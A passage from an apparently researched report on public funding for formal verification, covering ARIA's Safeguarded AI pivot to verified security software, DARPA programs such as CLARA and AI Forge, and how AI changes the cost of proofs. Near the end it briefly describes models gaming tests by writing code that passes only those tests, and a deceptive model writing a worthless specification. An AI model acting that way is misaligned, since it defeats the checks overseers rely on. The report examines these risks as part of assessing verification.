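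ARIA chose nine teams for the applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in the medicine supply chain and built mathematical models of it.

Most of the work on tools began with theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. Only four of the titles mention learning, neural networks or AI agents, and two of those projects have closed. Titles are a crude guide, since a University of Birmingham project on certificates for systems with random behavior could also help with neural networks. But most of this money went into general mathematics for describing systems, which might later be used in proofs about AI systems.

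### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025 ARIA canceled the machine learning grant shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that ARIA would probably reject every applicant, because companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer, on hearing this, asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

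Dalrymple believed the £18 million would pay for results that would exist without it, so ARIA moved the money to the tools, which companies were not building. Public funders rarely cancel a large grant for this reason, especially so quickly.

ARIA then also moved the program's applications from fields such as energy and clinical trials to cybersecurity. It dropped the next round of grants for those fields but let the existing projects finish. *Safeguarded AI* explains that the program had relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, and that events had proved this wrong. If anyone can use a powerful model directly, a gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to use one. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

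Dalrymple gave two reasons for working on software. Results come faster than in physical systems, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control also now use the internet to send data that once traveled on dedicated wires. He suggested a verified firewall for these connections as a first demonstration and cited HACMS as evidence that verified software can resist attack. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS at DARPA, has since become ARIA's chief executive. Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, has replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser to it.

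The change moved Safeguarded AI away from verifying AI systems and toward using AI to help with verification. Networks that control machines are still part of the theory and a possible later application. But while a verified firewall would make a power station harder for a person or an AI to attack, verifying the firewall would not prove anything about an AI model.

### The 2026 funding call

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for verified security software. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes how AI is helping attackers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

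ARIA estimates that a robust defense against attacks on software would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. This excludes attacks that trick people or tamper with suppliers, which a proof about software would not stop. The estimate is weak because ARIA gets the total cost of cybercrime by extending an old trend, a method it calls naive. But even a thousandth of the estimate would be 50 times the call's budget.

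ARIA plans to fund three to six Blue Teams to build and verify software, and one independent Red Team to attack it. Each Blue Team will receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and the Red Team £2 million to £3 million. Possible targets include network defenses for critical infrastructure, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers.

The teams will work in eight-week cycles. Each Blue Team will spend six weeks building and proving, the Red Team will attack for one week, and everyone will spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. HACMS had 18-month phases, and its attackers had six weeks with the vehicles. ARIA's Red Team can watch the Blue Teams' work throughout, so it won't need as long to understand each system, but it has to attack all of them in every cycle. A week without a break-in will therefore be weaker evidence of security than the HACMS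 tests provided.

ARIA expects each Blue Team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. A team working from September 1, 2026 to the end of November 2027 would have time for eight cycles. Its computing could cost £1.6 million, or 46 to 64 percent of its grant, and its members would work a total of 2.5 to 5 person-years. The first seL4 proof and its tools took more than 20 person-years and comparatively little computing.

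Judging by public information, the call is behind schedule. ARIA planned to tell the first applicants its decisions by July 31, but in early December it was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to announce the winners "in the coming months". Applications for a second round closed on October 31. In its *ARIA* listing, Innovate UK Business Connect gave November 30 as the decision date and warned that ARIA might make no awards. Teams that start in December will have about a year, enough for six cycles.

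### Other programs and how much of their money is for proof

DARPA's *CLARA* program comes closer to verifying AI systems. In the program description, DARPA criticizes the usual approach of attaching a reasoning tool to a finished language model because it gives weak assurance. CLARA's researchers are to combine machine learning and automated reasoning more closely, so that a system's conclusions rest on proofs. In a hospital, for example, a network might estimate how much of a drug a patient can tolerate, and logical rules might derive the dose. The proof would show that the dose follows from the estimate and the rules, but the estimate could still be wrong.

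DARPA also wants people to understand the proofs. In DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), an applicant asked whether building proofs from approved building blocks would be enough to show that people can understand them, or whether teams should plan studies with human subjects. DARPA replied that only independent evaluators might need permission for such studies. The researchers may therefore never test their explanations on people. A DARPA amendment (2026) set the expected start at June 22, 2026, and SamSearch's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026) lists a limit of $2 million per award.

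DARPA's Exponentiating Mathematics program, or expMath, pays for AI that helps mathematicians find and prove results. It began in January 2026 and is to last 36 months (HigherGov, 2025). It has 13 teams (NYU Tandon, *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*). One team, which includes the mathematician Terence Tao, has $5 million over three years (UCLA Samueli, *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI*, 2026). If every team received that much, the program would cost $65 million, but DARPA has not published a total. Better AI provers for mathematics would probably help verify software too.

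The largest American effort on the safety of AI models mostly involves methods other than formal verification. In June 2026 DARPA and the NSF announced AI Forge, which will pay universities to work on 15 research challenges. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), these concern understanding how models reach their decisions, keeping models under human control, and making them resist attack. The work on control is meant to produce "strong, verifiable evidence" that a model stays within bounds, which might include proofs. Granted AI, a commercial site about research funding, reports awards of $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to one year.

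Britain has a second relevant program at ARIA, Scaling Trust, which has £49.8 million to help AI agents deal safely with one another. ARIA's *Funding* page says part of the program is research to turn security that has only been tested into "provable guarantees". The UK AI Security Institute has funded 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and society from AI risks, with up to £200,000 each, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. This funding totals at most £4 million and was not intended specifically for proof.

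| Program | Published amount | Dates | Money for proof | Proofs about AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | mid-2024 to end of 2027 | most of it | some |
| Scaling Trust | £49.8 million | open to applicants in late 2026 | part | part |
| CLARA | up to $2 million an award | from June 2026 | part | yes |
| expMath | $5 million for one of 13 teams | 2026 to 2028 | much of it | no |
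| AI Forge | $750,000 to $3 million an award | up to one year each | little, if any | little, if any |
| AISI's systemic safety grants | up to £4 million | one round | none stated | no |

Other recent public money, such as Cyberagentur's €42 million in Germany and DARPA's PROVERS program, goes to proofs about ordinary computer systems. The known charitable grants do too, including the Foresight Institute's grant to extend the seL4 proofs and RAND's grant for Galois's work on infrastructure code. Across all these programs, public bodies pay much more for AI-assisted proofs than for proofs about AI. No funder separately publishes what it spends on proofs about AI, but the total is probably a few tens of millions of dollars at most.

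### Size and duration

The table compares Safeguarded AI with three of the earlier efforts. The 2026 amounts are rough and assume that prices have risen about 60 percent since the first seL4 proof and the development of Atelier B, and about 40 percent since the middle of HACMS.

| Work | Amount at the time | In 2026 money | Length of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, first proof | $3 million to $6 million | $5 million to $10 million | 5 years, during about a decade of block funding |
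| Atelier B | €3 million | €5 million | 5 years, then orders for metro lines |
| HACMS | $103 million | $145 million | about 4.5 years |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | £59 million, or nearly $80 million | about 3.5 years |

Safeguarded AI has a little over half as much money as HACMS had, and 8 to 16 times what the first seL4 proof cost. But ARIA has divided the money among dozens of teams, while nearly all the money for the seL4 proof went to one group with one goal. The seL4 group also kept that goal for five years, whereas ARIA replaced a large part of its plan after less than a year and a half.

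Given how fast AI was improving, keeping to the old plan would probably have been worse. But nobody in the program can count on having the years that a hard theoretical problem may need. Abstract interpretation and Coq had each existed for about two decades before they were used to build Astrée and CompCert, respectively. AI may shorten such delays, but a one-year AI Forge award is a poor way to find out whether anyone can write a specification for a general model.

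Like Rodin in 2012, Safeguarded AI also needs someone to pay for its tools after the program ends, and ARIA has a year left to find a funder. The tools will be open source, and Ammann expects their most important uses to come once the program is over. She lists their maintenance, documentation and governance among the questions she has not yet answered.

### How far the cost of proof has fallen

The argument against more long-term public funding is that AI is making proofs so cheap that companies will pay for them themselves. ARIA's call for proposals cites a 2025 benchmark in which AI models had to write a program and its proof for each of 12,504 formal specifications. Without special training, models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny's solver handles many proof obligations automatically, while Lean proofs usually have to spell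 out more of the argument. Newer models would probably do better in all three languages.

The models on this benchmark received finished specifications, and their success rate doesn't measure what verification costs. Philipp's estimate of a 20- to 40-fold saving in human effort covers one small project and a modest property. Neither source measures how much AI would save on a proof as demanding as seL4's.

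Even a 20-fold cut in the cost of proof could remove much of the market failure described earlier. In the example of 20 firms that share a component, the proof would cost $175,000 instead of $3.5 million. It would save each firm $200,000, so a single firm would gain by paying for it alone.

But AI may not reduce every part of the cost equally. Suppose a quarter of the $3.5 million pays people to work out and review the specification, and that part stays the same. The proof would then cost about $1 million, and at least six firms would have to share it. Specification takes a larger share of the work in train control. Writing requirements took about half of the recorded labor on New York's Canarsie Line, and an AI that did all the interactive proof for free would have saved only 16 percent.

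AI can also help with specifications, for example by showing people surprising cases that a specification allows. ARIA is right that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" when the AI only writes the proof. But if the same AI also writes the specification, an error-prone or deceptive model could prove something worthless. Ammann acknowledges that AI's benefit for this work still depends partly on how reliable and well-behaved the models are.

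The savings may matter most for maintaining proofs. One new seL4 feature needed a person-year of re-verification, which a 20-fold saving would cut to less than three weeks. But at ARIA's estimate of up to £200,000 every eight weeks, one team would spend up to £1.3 million (about $1.7 million) a year on computing, more than the salaries of five people maintaining seL4's proofs. Maintaining an existing proof should need far less computing than building new systems, and the price of computing may fall, but somebody still has to pay for it and take responsibility for the result.

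Cheap proof will probably reduce the need for public money to verify ordinary software, especially where the specification is short and stable. It will reduce that need less for AI models that nobody knows how to specify, because without a specification there is no theorem worth proving.

### What AI companies will pay for

AI companies have a strong reason to pay to train models to write proofs. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to write code that works only on those tests. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to exploit, because the code must be correct for every input. A model can still exploit a weak specification. Dalrymple says that companies are eager for new and difficult tasks of this kind, and ARIA plans to release its tools so that companies can use them in training.

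Companies including Amazon, Anthropic and the start-up SkyLabs AI have also paid for proofs about code. BlueRock and Runtime Verification have moved into controlling AI agents, which suggests that customers will also pay to limit what a model can do. Such limits are useful even if nobody can prove how the model will behave.

These sources show much less evidence of companies paying outsiders to prove things about their models. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* reports the largest private sum for safety research among them, $250 million in computing that Nvidia promised to British laboratories over five years. That is about three times the budget of Safeguarded AI, but it is computing rather than salaries, and the announcement did not detail how the laboratories would share it. One general explanation, from DARPA, is that many of the AI problems most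 important to national security have no immediate commercial use. DARPA had an interest in finding such a gap because it was launching a program to fill it, but its explanation fits the earlier record. A developer that proved its model safe would pay the whole cost, while much of the benefit would go to people who never bought the model.

Companies can't buy a proof of a property that nobody can state, so the lack of private money for such proofs does not settle the matter. A fairer test is whether companies pay for proofs of properties that people can already specify. One candidate is the isolation of the servers that run a model, which ARIA lists among its targets. A developer would benefit directly from a proof that attackers can't steal its model, so companies will probably pay for one if it becomes cheap enough.

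It is harder to find a buyer for a proof meant to convince outsiders. Ammann points out that a regulator would need good reason to believe the proof concerns the model actually in use. The developer may also refuse to reveal the model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, might solve both problems, but Ammann says adapting them to systems this large needs further research. Airbus paid for proofs partly because they could replace tests that its regulator required. An AI company would have a similar reason to pay for this research only if a regulator or a large customer gave it credit for the result.
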